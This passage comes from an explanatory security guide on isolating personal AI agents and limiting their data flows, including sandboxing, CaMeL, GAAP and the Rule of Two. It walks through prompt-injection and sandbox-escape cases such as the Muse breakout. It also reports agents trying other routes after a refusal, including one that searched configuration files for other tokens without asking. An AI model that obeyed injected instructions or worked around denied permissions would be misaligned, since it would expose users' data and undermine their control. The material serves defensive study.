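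But the participants were judging drawings, and none had to hand over a password, so the study shows that people like the service, not that they would accept the access a particular product requires. Some saw the danger even so. One wrote that if someone hacked the app, "all your important data is in one place".

Defenders of least privilege reply that an assistant can do many kinds of tasks without holding all the access at once. It can receive permission for each task as it arises, as in the invoice example. This works well for paying, sending and deleting, because these actions usually come late in a task, when details such as the recipient and amount are already known and the software can limit the permission to them.

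The reply is weaker for searching, because a search happens before anyone knows which data the task needs. The plumber may have sent the invoice through a billing company under the subject "Your document is ready". A search limited to the plumber's address would miss it, so some component has to search the whole mailbox. The mail service also may not offer permission to read only part of the mailbox, as with Google's scopes.

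A broker can reduce the problem by holding the mail token, running the search and passing only the five best matches to the model. An attacker who steered the assistant could still search for messages about password resets, so the broker would have to withhold those. It would also have to limit the number of searches, because twenty searches with five results each could expose up to 100 messages. Anyone who took over the broker would have access to the entire mailbox.

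Some tasks have no end. If she asks the assistant to tell her whenever something urgent arrives, it needs to read her mail day and night. A short-lived token doesn't help if the software keeps renewing it. She could have the mail service forward the assistant only messages from a few chosen senders, but then it wouldn't alert her to an urgent message from anyone else.

Small permissions can also add up. Microsoft warns that permissions for mail, files and other tools may each look safe but together allow actions that nobody approved as a whole. If each new task adds a permission and none expires, the assistant will eventually have the broad access that the limits were meant to prevent.

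An agent may also look for a way around a refusal. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are designed to try other routes after a user denies a request. In one of Anthropic's internal incidents, an agent hit a login error and, without asking, began searching configuration files for other tokens. If the bank refuses the assistant's payment token but her browser is still logged in, the assistant could try to pay through the bank's website. A permission for one task limits the agent only if older, broader access is removed.

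Least privilege therefore reduces a general assistant's usefulness only a little when it acts, but much more when it searches or monitors data. A user who wants it to search all her mail has to accept that anyone who manipulates the assistant may be able to search that mail too.

### Cutting off a compromised agent

If the user suspects that an attacker controls her assistant, she should work from a device that the assistant can't reach. The order of the steps matters, because an attacker who still has a working token can undo her repairs.

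1. **Stop the agent.** Quit the app, its browser extension and any background helper. If it also runs in the cloud, stop it from the account's website, since closing the laptop will not. Copy its logs and memory for later inspection before deleting anything.
2. **Revoke its tokens.** Start with the mail account, because an attacker can use it to reset other passwords. Then go through every account in the access table and check that each token has stopped working. Cline's developers deleted the wrong token, and the attacker used the one they had missed.
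3. **End every session.** Use each account's option to log out on all devices. A stolen cookie may otherwise keep working after a password change. Remove unfamiliar devices linked to messaging apps as well.
4. **Change exposed secrets.** Replace the mail password first, then any password, key or recovery code that the assistant could read. Cancel the payment card. Check the mailbox for new forwarding rules and recovery addresses, which could let the attacker back in.
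5. **Inspect memory and scheduled tasks.** Pirch and colleagues describe agents that wake at set times to run saved jobs, and they warn that malicious text can persist when an agent condenses its memory. If she can't tell which entries are safe, she should delete them all and install a clean copy.
6. **Find out what happened.** Compare the assistant's log with the records kept by her bank and mail service, since an attacker may have altered the log. Dispute any false payments and warn the people who received messages in her name.

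Microsoft advises companies to practise shutting down an agent and reversing its actions before they need to. A user can test part of this in a few minutes by revoking the assistant's mail token and then asking it to find an invoice that her plumber emailed her. If it still finds the invoice, it has another route to her mail, and that route belongs in the access table.

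## Separating the agent from the machine and its parts from each other

A user can revoke a token only once she suspects a break-in. Isolation works earlier because the operating system or hardware denies the attacker's code access, even if no one has noticed the attack.

An agent needs two boundaries. One surrounds the whole agent and protects the machine, so that an attacker who takes over the agent can't install programs on the laptop or open files outside the agent's reach. The other separates the agent's components and protects the user's data from a flawed parser or a malicious plug-in. If a product has only the outer boundary, an attacker who exploits its image library could still reach its mail token. Jamieson O'Reilly, for example, didn't need to break out of the OpenClaw container he entered, because the agent inside could already read its own credentials and chat history.

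### How OpenSSH splits one program in two

Privilege separation means dividing a program so that most of its code runs without special access. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) applies it to OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to a computer over a network.

The OpenSSH server needs root access because it checks passwords and opens sessions for any user. It also has to read data from strangers who have not logged in yet. One process used to do both jobs, so a bug in the code that read the data could give a stranger control of the whole machine. OpenSSH now divides the jobs between separate processes.

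1. When someone connects, a process with root access, called the monitor, starts a second process, the child.
2. The child gives up its privileges. It switches to an otherwise unused user ID, and its file system shrinks to an empty folder in which it can't create files.
3. The child reads everything that arrives over the network. When it needs something only root can do, such as checking a password, it sends the monitor a request.
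4. The monitor checks whether it allows that request at that stage of the login. At the start it accepts only two kinds of request, and it shuts down if it receives an invalid one.
5. After a successful login, the child hands its state to the monitor and exits. The monitor starts a new child with the permissions of the person who logged in and no others.

The design of the child's requests to the monitor matters as much as the split between them. For example, when the server has to prove its identity by signing data with a secret key, the monitor signs the data and returns only the signature, so an attacker who controls the child can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

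Provos and colleagues changed about 950 of OpenSSH's 44,000 lines and added about 3,000 new ones. About two-thirds of the code, including outside libraries, then ran without privileges. A login took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775, a difference within the measurement error.

They also examined five known flaws, some discovered only after they had designed the split, and concluded that the split would have contained all five. One was in zlib, a compression library from another project, so an audit of OpenSSH's own code could not have found it. Their estimate that two-thirds of future flaws would give an attacker no extra privileges is rougher, because it assumes that flaws are spread evenly over the code. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

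The fifth step limits how far an agent's developer can copy this design. After the login, the child process can open all of the user's files, because OpenSSH's design is meant to protect the machine's root account. A personal agent mainly puts the user's own files and accounts at risk, so its developer also has to limit which of them each part of the agent can reach.

### The same split in a browser

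Browsers come closer to what an agent needs. Chrome handles web pages' text, images and JavaScript in sandboxed renderer processes. To open a file on the computer, a renderer must go through a separate browser process that has more access. An attacker who exploits a flaw in the JavaScript engine, such as the one OX Security found in Cursor's outdated copy, normally controls only a renderer and needs a second flaw to reach the user's files.

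Desktop Chrome also runs different websites in separate renderer processes, so a malicious page doesn't share a process with the user's bank, and a flaw that exposes one site's data doesn't automatically expose the other's. But an agent that operates the browser in the user's logged-in profile can read both pages and copy text between them, so this boundary protects her much less.

### An agent with parsers and a broker

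Suppose the restaurant emails the dinner assistant its menu as a PDF. In a divided design, the broker holds the mail token and downloads the attachment. It starts a parser process that has no network connection, no tokens and an empty folder, and passes it that one file, already open. The parser returns plain text, the broker checks the text's length and format, and the parser exits. If a malformed image in the menu lets an attacker run code, the attacker controls a process that contains one menu and cannot send it anywhere.

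OpenSSH's monitor also gives the child already-open files that the child could not open itself. Each of these files works like one of Hardy's capabilities.

The broker should start a new parser for every file. If one process opened all of her attachments, an attacker could use the menu to take over that process, then read her bank statement when the process opened it. Plug-ins also need to be isolated. A weather plug-in can run in its own process, with a connection to one weather service and no access to files.

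The component that runs the language model doesn't need access tokens either. It can send the broker a request to search the mailbox or pay a bill, and the broker can apply the previous section's limits on recipients, amounts and searches.

Splitting the program this way does little against prompt injection. A parser that works correctly still returns any instructions somebody wrote in the menu, and an attacker who controls the parser can add their own. The developer therefore has to treat everything a parser returns as untrusted text.

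The broker's rules can also fail, particularly when they depend on recognising sensitive content. A broker can check a payee or count searches exactly, but it has no exact test for whether an email would help a thief. Muse, for example, has a filter that removes one-time passcodes from email before the agent reads it. According to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, Meta paid $90,000 to a researcher who got passcodes past the filter with specially formatted text, and says it has fixed the weakness.

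### Five ways to enforce a boundary

The usual ways to isolate a program differ mainly in how much of the host computer the program still uses. An operating-system sandbox enforces rules about what a process may open or call. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but uses the host's kernel. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer with its own kernel, and a program called a hypervisor runs it on the host.

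| Boundary | What it shares with the host | What would break it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate user account | Kernel, installed programs and any files open to all accounts | A flaw that gives one account more privileges, or careless file permissions | No purchase, but the user has to move files between accounts |
| Operating-system sandbox | Kernel and the system services its rules allow | A kernel flaw, a flaw in an allowed service, or a rule that allows too much | Almost no delay, but somebody has to write the rules |
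| Container | Kernel | A kernel flaw, or administrator powers granted to the container | A quick start and some setup |
| Virtual machine | Hardware, hypervisor and the host software that handles its disks and network | A flaw in the hypervisor or in that host software | More memory and usually a slower start |
| Separate device | The local network, and any account or folder used on both devices | An attack over the network or through synced files | A second computer to buy and keep updated |

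A user who runs her assistant on a spare laptop protects the files on her main one, but if she logs in to her mail on the spare, her mailbox is as exposed as before.

Developers can combine these boundaries, and start-up time affects which one suits which part. sysdesign-wiki's *Figma — Server-side sandboxing* (2026) reports that the first call to a virtual machine that was not already running took up to 10 seconds before engineers at the design software company tuned the system. If the assistant opened 40 attachments a day with a 10-second delay for each, the user would wait almost seven minutes. Forty extra processes would add less than a third of a second at the overhead Provos and colleagues measured. A virtual machine is therefore a reasonable choice for the whole agent, which starts rarely. Sandboxed processes are better for parsers, unless the developer keeps spare virtual machines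 running.

A tight boundary can also reduce approval prompts. If a command can change only a temporary folder and can't use the network, there is little need for the user to approve it.

### Why an old kernel weakens a container

A program in a container sends its requests for files, memory and network connections to the host's kernel. An attacker who exploits a flaw in that kernel can gain root access to the host, and from there reach every other container on it. Updating the software inside the container doesn't fix the flaw, because the kernel is part of the host. A developer could ship a container full of current libraries, and a user could still run it on a kernel that is two years out of date.

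On Macs and Windows computers, the common container programs run Linux containers inside a virtual machine. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel, and the user has to keep the container program updated to get kernel fixes.

Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes the security company Depthfirst warning that containers "are no longer a security boundary". By late September 2026, Depthfirst had counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published that year. It also said the major Linux distributions were slow to pass on the fixes.

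The count makes containers look weaker than they are, because it includes flaws in drivers and optional features that an ordinary container can't reach. The article's main example, a flaw that the company XBOW found with an AI system, can be exploited only by a program with network administration rights, which containers don't get by default. But old code can become a wider risk. This flaw was in a feature for IBM mainframes that few people had examined before a later kernel change let the same code run on ordinary computers.

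An attacker needs only one kernel flaw he can reach to escape a container. An outdated kernel has flaws that are already published, and models such as Mythos can help him exploit them. A container on a current kernel is still a useful barrier, but one on an old kernel may not stop an attacker who tries to escape.

Virtual machines resist such attacks better, because breaking the kernel inside one gives the attacker only that machine. But they depend on the host's virtualisation code, which can have flaws too. SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape* describes one that had been in Linux since 2010. Most installations use the affected part only when they run one virtual machine inside another, which helps explain why few people had reviewed it.

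In October 2026 Paulos Yibelo, a researcher at pwn.ai, disclosed a flaw in the host kernel's networking code and used it to break out of Firecracker, Amazon's software for small virtual machines. According to iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout*, nothing inside the virtual machine can fix such a flaw, so the operator has to update the host's kernel and restart the host. Yibelo had left out a protective layer that production systems are meant to use, and Amazon said its own cloud services were not affected.

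Despite these flaws, companies that run agents are adopting small virtual machines, often called microVMs. Microsoft's *Security Overview* for its Azure SRE Agent, which looks after cloud systems, states that each agent runs its tools in a separate microVM. The service discards raw query results but keeps summaries in the conversation, so an attacker who reached the conversation could still read part of what the agent had fetched. *This Shit is Hard*, from the software-security company Chainguard, describes running Claude Code inside a microVM while a supervisor program holds the credentials.

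### Does each Muse agent have its own computer?

When it launched Muse in September, Meta (2026) said that each person's agent "runs on its own dedicated computer in the cloud" and that no one else's agent can reach that computer. The computer is a virtual machine that stores the person's data and the credentials for the services they connect. A second agent, Sentinel, runs on the same machine and must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Meta also said that Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

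If the boundary holds, a stranger who hijacks his own Muse can't read another user's data, and programs that her Muse runs in the cloud can't damage her laptop. The boundary can't keep her mail from her own Muse, because the agent has to fetch the mail to summarise it. It also doesn't cover the Muse apps on her phone and laptop. In the Signal tests, Muse got the messages through permissions on those devices.

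The virtual machine doesn't keep her data from Meta either. It runs on Meta's infrastructure, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta said that later in 2026 it would introduce a version that encrypts the whole machine with a key only the user holds, "so not even Meta can access it", which implies that Meta can access the standard version.

The security firm NebuSec has tested these boundaries most thoroughly. According to TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats*, the researchers prepared a malicious web page and got Muse to export it as a PDF, which Muse does with the Chromium browser. This let them run code in the agent's environment. They could then use a weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests to send the user's conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also change what Muse remembered.

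Next, they used flaws in the Linux kernel to escape the agent's container and gain root access to the user's virtual machine. There they could read the stored credentials and bypass Sentinel. They did not show a way to reach Meta's host or other users' machines. Meta fixed the flaws before NebuSec published them, and there were no reports of real attacks.

The outer boundary held as far as NebuSec tested it, but an attacker could still have taken nearly everything one user had given Muse. Code running in the agent's environment could read the conversations and memories even before the container failed. Breaking the kernel then defeated both the container and Sentinel, because they were on the same virtual machine.

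Some evidence points to flaws in the outer boundary too. UNN's *Vulnerability was discovered in Meta’s Muse AI agent before launch* summarises a report by 404 Media, which relied on internal documents and an unnamed source at Meta. A few weeks before the launch, engineers found several flaws, at least one of which could have let an ordinary Muse user escape the virtual machine and reach confidential Meta databases. Several teams worked nights and weekends to fix them in time.

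An attacker who gets past the login doesn't have to break any isolation. About four months before the launch, a researcher got past the login on virtual machines that Meta's staff were using for tests and read conversations and tokens, according to eWEEK. The login check accepted a label that a local proxy added to each request, and after Meta changed its systems, requests from outside carried the label too. Meta paid the researcher $300,000, the largest award in a programme that has paid about $1.2 million for 64 valid findings. OpenClaw's control panel had a very similar fault.

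Another flaw, reported in September, could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine, including her emails and files (The Straits Times, *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports*). The attacker would have had to trick her into giving Muse a malicious link, and she would then have had to click "allow" on a warning (Asianet Newsable, *META Stock Drops 3.4%*). Meta responded by making the warning more visible, which may help, but a user tired of prompts could still click through it.

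### Files that leave the sandbox

Isolation can fail even when the sandbox has no flaw. Suppose an agent runs in a sandbox and may write to one folder that the user's other programs also use. Later, a trusted program outside the sandbox opens a file from that folder and acts on its contents with the user's full access. The sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agent only wrote a file where it was allowed to.

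The user and the developer have to treat files that come out of a sandbox as untrusted and keep them out of folders whose contents other programs load automatically, because tighter rules for what the agent can read or run don't make those files safe. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for software developers, describes a suitable arrangement in its guide to sandboxes. A broker sets the file and network rules before the agent's code starts, collects only the outputs declared in advance, and then destroys the environment.

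### Where to put the broker

The NebuSec attack is a good reason to keep the broker and its tokens off the machine where the agent runs. In Chainguard's arrangement, for instance, an attacker who gained root access inside the microVM would not find the credentials there. The attacker could still send requests to the supervisor, but would need another flaw, in the supervisor or in the software that runs the virtual machine, to copy the credentials or change the supervisor's rules.

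For the dinner assistant, this means a sandboxed parser for each file, a virtual machine for the model's tools, and a broker outside that machine. If three layers are too much work for a small developer, the parsers are the place to start, because they handle strangers' files and need so little access that the user wouldn't notice they were isolated.

A buyer can't change how a finished product is built, but she can ask its maker where it stores her tokens and whether the code that opens attachments runs under the same kernel as the part that stores them. A maker who says only that the agent has its own virtual machine hasn't answered either question.

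Even with the broker on a separate machine, an attacker who steers the assistant may be able to make it search the user's mail for medical results. Whether the attacker sees them depends on where the assistant can send data.

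## Controlling where private data can go

Suppose a stranger sends an email instructing the dinner assistant to find its user's medical results and forward them to him. The assistant has permission to read and send her mail, so a broker that checks only those two permissions would approve both steps. The attack also doesn't need to break out of any sandbox. To stop it, software has to check what data is being sent and to whom.

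### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", named the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. An attacker needs all three to steal data, because the untrusted content carries the attacker's instructions to the agent, which must then be able to read the private data and send it out.

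An agent can send data out without a "send" function, which makes this route easy to overlook. It can put the data in the address of an image it loads, as in EchoLeak, or in a link it shows the user to click. A single connector can also supply all three parts. GitHub's official MCP server could read issues that anyone had posted, open private projects and publish proposed changes, so an attacker needed no other tool. A mail account that the agent can both read and send from has the same problem.

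Companies have usually stopped such attacks by blocking the route that private data takes out of the system. Willison points out that they can't do this for users who combine tools from different makers, and he advises those users to avoid the combination altogether. He doesn't trust filters to solve the problem, and considers a 95% detection rate a failing grade in web security.

### Meta's Rule of Two

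Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. Until developers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta advises, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy input.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

A new session starts without any text from the previous one. Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, for example by deleting an email or making a payment.

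The trifecta covers only data theft, while the Rule of Two also covers damage, because property C includes making changes and property B includes sensitive systems that may hold no secrets. Willison tells users to avoid the full combination, whereas Meta accepts all three properties if a person approves the agent's actions or the developer has another reliable check.

Three requests to the dinner assistant show the difference. For the second request, the assistant's mail token lets it read and delete mail but not send it. For the third, it uses a browser with no logged-in accounts and can't open the user's mail or files.

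| Request | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer my friends' emails about dinner" | Complete | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | Have private mail forwarded |
| "Delete newsletters older than a year" | No way to send data out | A, B and C, so it needs supervision | Have other mail deleted |
| "Book a table for four on Friday" | No private accounts or files | A and C, so it may run alone | Have false bookings made in her name |

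The last request passes both tests, but an attacker could plant a restaurant review containing instructions for the assistant to reserve tables across town. The restaurants would lose business, and the user would get angry calls from them. The attacker might also obtain her name and phone number, which she had to supply for the booking.

Willison at first praised the rule for covering changes to state, in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). He then posted a correction in a Hacker News thread about the article. He wrote that combining untrusted input with the ability to change state can do harm even without private data, but that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity. Meta also warns that the rule does not cover an agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers.

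Meta suggests three ways for an email assistant to satisfy the rule. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, work without any sensitive data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has checked the draft. The last option suits the first request, because the assistant needs to write to only two friends. Trusting senders is riskier, since an attacker may have taken over a friend's account.

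The rule applies to a whole session. If the assistant has read a stranger's email and a medical result, it needs supervision even to send a friend the restaurant's address. The software can allow the address and block the medical result only if it tracks each piece of data separately.

### How labels track data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, updates the labels as a program uses the data, and checks them before any data leaves the system. A label can record who may see the data (confidentiality) and which sources influenced it (integrity).

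Suppose the user and her friends Ana and Ben may see the restaurant's address, while only the user and her doctor may see the medical result. If a program combines two pieces of data, x and y, the people who may see the result are those who may see both:

readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

Only the user is in both groups, so the program can't send anyone else a message containing both facts. Sources accumulate instead:

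sources(x combined with y) = sources(x) ∪ sources(y).

If the program builds a message from her contact list and a stranger's email, the message carries both sources in its label.

Labels must also carry over to decisions based on private data. A hijacked assistant could send "See you on Friday" to one address if a medical test was positive and to another if it was negative. Neither message contains the result, but someone who controls both addresses learns it. The software therefore has to apply the medical label to every action that depends on the test. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticises FIDES, another information-flow system for agents, because its confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover this kind of leak.

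Language models make labels spread quickly. Nobody can reliably tell which words in a prompt influenced the model's answer, so a cautious system gives the answer every label in the prompt. If an ordinary agent reads all its material into one prompt, everything it produces would soon carry every label. CaMeL and GAAP, two systems for controlling agents, reduce this by having the model write a plan that ordinary code then carries out.

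### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which proposes an extension, describes CaMeL as combining labels with Willison's earlier "dual LLM" design, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. Suppose the user asks, "Email the restaurant's address to Ana," and the address is in the restaurant's confirmation email.

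1. **Planner.** A privileged model receives the user's request but no emails. It writes a short program to find the confirmation, extract the restaurant's address, look up Ana in the contacts and send her the address.
2. **Interpreter.** An ordinary program called the interpreter runs the plan. It fetches the confirmation and labels it with its source and permitted readers.
3. **Quarantined model.** A second model, which has no tools, reads the confirmation and returns the address in the format the plan specified.
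4. **Labels.** The interpreter copies the email's label to the address and records which values depend on which.
5. **Policy check.** Before it sends the message, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The policy might require that the recipient come from the user's contacts and be allowed to read everything in the message.

If the confirmation contains a hidden instruction to forward the medical results, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model can't send anything. The plan already exists and doesn't include opening the results. But the attacker could still make the quarantined model return a false address and send Ana to the wrong place.

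The policy check matters most when the plan takes a recipient from untrusted text. If the user asks the assistant to send her receipt to the address given in a confirmation email, an attacker can change that address without changing the plan. The interpreter can detect this because the address still has the email's label.

CaMeL's main weakness is that its planner must choose the steps before the agent reads the data. It can plan for "Find the invoice and pay it," but not for "Do what the plumber asks in his email." *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks in AgentDojo and still completed many tasks. But only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through.

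Li and colleagues therefore wrote 60 tasks that require replanning. Each also includes a helpful instruction from outside, such as a checkout page's instruction to log in first. CaMeL completed far fewer of these tasks than an undefended agent, and a later paper on GAAP reports that CaMeL scored 0%. The published comparison of defences used GPT-4o, an older model. A newer model might write better plans, but with CaMeL it would still have to write them before seeing the checkout page.

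Plans also become harder to protect when one agent gives work to another. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains that text from a tool can end up inside the instruction that the second agent receives, even if each agent uses CaMeL. The paper's version of CaMeL passes this text separately from the instruction and keeps its labels. The tests used only a trivial policy, so they don't show how well agents would work under realistic rules.

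### GAAP, step by step

Stanley, Verma and colleagues designed GAAP, short for Guaranteed Accounting for Agent Privacy, on the assumption that an attacker may control the model and some of the services it uses. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) describes how it stops the agent from giving private data to anyone the user hasn't approved. For the message to Ana, it would work like this:

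1. The user asks the assistant to email the restaurant's address to Ana. She leaves private details out of the request, because GAAP treats the request as public.
2. The model writes a plan in a small language that has only tool calls and conditions. The plan refers to Ana's email address by name, and GAAP keeps the address itself in a private database.
3. GAAP runs the plan and labels the confirmation and Ana's email address as it retrieves them.
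4. If a model has to read the confirmation to extract the restaurant's address, GAAP first checks whether the user allows the model's provider to see that email.
5. Before sending the message, GAAP reads an annotation, a short description of the mail tool, to find out who will receive the data. It then looks for a saved permission to share the labelled data with Ana. If it finds none, it asks the user and saves her answer.
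6. GAAP logs what it disclosed and to whom. If the assistant gave a booking site her phone number last week, GAAP assumes that the site's pages may now contain it and labels them accordingly.

Unlike CaMeL, GAAP lets the model write a new plan after reading a result, if the user permits the model to see that result. Every label on that result then applies to every call in the new plan. A hidden instruction in the confirmation could cause the model to write a plan that sends the medical results to a stranger. GAAP would find no permission for this and would ask the user about it.

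The hijacked plan could still delete her mail, because GAAP protects only confidentiality. Stanley and colleagues suggest combining it with systems that protect the agent's actions, such as CaMeL.

### What GAAP's tests found

The researchers tried seven kinds of attack on 20 tasks. One attack hid a fake error message in a file, with instructions for the agent to email a list of all the user's files to an outside address. Another made the agent choose between two tools based on whether the user had diabetes.

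| Measure | Ordinary agent | GAAP |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of attack that worked on at least one task | 7 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Tasks completed in the researchers' own set of 20 | Highest score | 2 fewer |
| Tasks completed in AgentDojo | Similar | Similar |
| Tasks completed in AgentDyn | Higher | About 10% worse |
| Model cost for AgentDojo and AgentDyn together | $28.25 | $80.78 |
| Average time per task in those two sets | 28 seconds | 188 seconds |

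Two other defences, which both rely on a model's judgement, each let five of the seven attacks succeed on some tasks. The test was smaller than it looks, because the researchers expected attacks to work in only about 64 of the 140 combinations of attack and task. It also used fixed attacks, though new wording should help an attacker less against GAAP than against a filter, because GAAP's code enforces the permissions whatever the model writes.

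The AgentDojo and AgentDyn results show how well the agent works with GAAP's plans, assuming the user approves every disclosure. They don't show how many tasks would fail because a user refused permission.

In one failed task, the plan called for a model to find the latest email about resetting a password. The model picked a message from a suspicious sender, and the remaining steps used that sender's address without checking it. The planner had written the instruction before it had any information about that message.

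Stanley and colleagues also ran CaMeL on AgentDojo, where it completed fewer tasks than GAAP. They used GPT-5 for CaMeL because it did much worse with GPT-5.6 Sol, the model they used for everything else. The CaMeL run cost $12.38, compared with $21.96 for GAAP, but only because GPT-5 is cheaper; the same amount of text would have cost about $39 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. They didn't test CaMeL's privacy because their tasks would have required putting private data in the prompt, and CaMeL doesn't protect data there.

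GAAP's guarantee depends on accurate annotations and on the user keeping private data out of her requests. It also covers only agents that use tools with defined inputs and outputs. An agent that can run any command is much harder to track.

### When the model is hijacked or too helpful

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) compares CaMeL with the paper's own system, ELBA, on AgentDojo's workplace-chat tasks. Every model resisted all 105 attacks, even with the policies switched off, so the comparison could not show whether the policies worked.

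ELBA makes the model write its programs in Haskell, a language whose type checker can reject forbidden actions before a program runs. While the program runs, ELBA also tracks what each agent has read. After an agent reads text from some source, it may do only what that source would be allowed to do, so an agent that has read a stranger's email can do no more than the stranger could.

To test the policies, Zhou and colleagues assumed that the attack had worked. Whenever a helper agent read an attacker's text, they replaced the agent's task with that text. They ran 735 such cases with each of four models.

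| ELBA's policies | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Off | 16% to 42%, depending on the model | 67% to 76% |
| On | None | 40% to 48% |

The policies stopped every attack, but under them each model failed between a third and just under half of the tasks it had completed without them. In the comparison without forced attacks, ELBA completed about twice as many tasks as CaMeL when both enforced policies. Zhou and colleagues argue that a strict policy is useful even if it blocks many legitimate actions, because the agent can perform the actions it allows and ask the user about the rest.

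An agent can also leak data without prompt injection, by trying to be helpful. Suppose an acquaintance creates a shared page for planning the dinner and asks the agent to add what it knows about each guest. The agent may write that Ben takes heart medication, which it learned from his emails. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of request and a subtler one, in which the outsider lists true and false claims and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The claims it doesn't delete are probably true.

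FlowSeal labels sensitive records with their owner and checks every attempt to write or share, whether or not the model detects a privacy risk. It reduced leaks through shared pages from 52.2% to 0.5%. In a live test with Gmail and the note-taking service Notion, the deletion trick revealed 34.7% of the sensitive items under an earlier defence and none under FlowSeal. FlowSeal completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative.

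FlowSeal still uses a model to judge whether a proposed message reveals a protected record, although that model doesn't receive the outsider's conversation. Shim and colleagues also excluded prompt injection from their tests, so FlowSeal does not replace CaMeL or GAAP.

### Simpler limits on where data can go

A user can't install CaMeL in a finished product, but some products offer simpler controls.

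| Control | What it prevents | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed recipients and sites | Data going straight to an unknown address | An approved service passes the data on |
| Drafts instead of sending | Messages the user hasn't had a chance to read | She sends a draft without reading it |
| Logged-out browsing | Web pages using her accounts | The agent misuses details from her request |
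| Chrome's limits on sites | Data moving to unrelated sites | Data moves between two sites the task needs |

A list of allowed sites has to exclude services that fetch web addresses or publish posts for anyone, because an attacker can use them to relay private data, as the EchoLeak attack did with a Microsoft Teams service. For a travel assistant, Meta recommends allowing only web addresses that come from trusted sources and blocking any that the agent constructs itself, since the agent could put private data in them.

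Even an agent restricted to a fixed list of addresses can leak a little data. If an attacker runs an allowed site with 1,024 pages, the agent's choice of page can convey log₂(1,024) = 10 bits. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, or about 13.3 bits, so two visits are enough to reveal it. A 2,000-character email at 8 bits a character would take 1,600 visits, which monitoring software could easily detect.

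Drafts work well for occasional replies, but reviewing them can lead to the approval fatigue described earlier. Logged-out browsing is a good default for comparing restaurants because it needs no attention from the user and the search rarely requires an account.

Google's Chrome browser has a more elaborate design. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes two lists of sites for each task, one that the agent may only read and one that it may read and act on. For the dinner, a review site would be on the first list and the booking site on the second, while the user's webmail would be on neither. Chrome can keep the agent from seeing content from unlisted sites, including advertisements embedded in a permitted page.

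A separate model, which isn't given web content, decides whether a new site is relevant. Another version of this model, the User Alignment Critic, receives only a description of each proposed action and can veto it. Google Cloud claims that the critic vetoes a hijacked action "instantly", but it can do so only if the description looks wrong, and a booking for the wrong restaurant might look normal.

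Some of Chrome's checks don't depend on a model. Chrome limits addresses written by the model to known public ones, and it asks the user before the agent opens sites on a list that includes banks and medical services. The first version, in December 2025, was simpler than the full design and tracked only the list of sites where the agent could act. Parker wrote that Google was still adjusting the system at that stage to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

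### Do labels end up restricting everything?

Critics of information-flow control have long objected that labels spread until a program can hardly send anything. Suppose the assistant writes a summary of 40 emails. The summary can go only to people allowed to read all 40, which probably leaves just the user. If she then asks the assistant to tell Ben one harmless fact from the summary, the labels will block the message.

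Stanley and colleagues reply that this caused none of GAAP's failures on their own 20 tasks. Annotations help by removing labels that can't apply. For instance, a food-ordering service needs a password but never returns it, so GAAP doesn't label the receipt as containing one. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, also describes a permissive method that lets agents process untrusted data and blocks only certain dangerous actions. Such methods can keep only the labels of data that influenced the model's answer, but a wrong guess about which data influenced it could let private data out.

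Twenty tasks are too few to settle the question for an assistant that handles someone's mail for years. GAAP's log keeps growing, and the most frequently used services will eventually have received much of the user's data. Unless the annotations are precise, nearly everything those services return will then carry many labels.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide who may see which data. In CaMeL, the developer writes the policies in advance and can't know that the user has fallen out with Ben. GAAP learns what is allowed from the user's answers to its questions, which averaged 1.5 per task in a test of 100 tasks. At that rate, a user with 20 tasks a day would have to answer about 30 questions.

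The designers reply that the number of questions falls as GAAP saves her answers. Without saved answers, tasks averaged 3.8 questions each, and one needed 57. But 80 of the 100 tasks were variations on the other 20, which made saved answers unusually useful. Stanley and colleagues suggest that a model could learn to answer for the user, though they acknowledge that this would give up the guarantee.

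Annotations also help the user answer GAAP's permission requests sensibly. With them, GAAP can request permission to send one named file to one address, rather than to share all her files with everyone the mail service can reach.

### Misleading text and faulty enforcement

An attacker can do harm without taking any data. A planted review could cause the assistant to treat a good restaurant as closed, and an email could give false bank details for the plumber. GAAP doesn't try to prevent this. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists manipulated output among the gaps in CaMeL, along with too much trust in the user's first request and leaks through side channels, such as how long the program runs.

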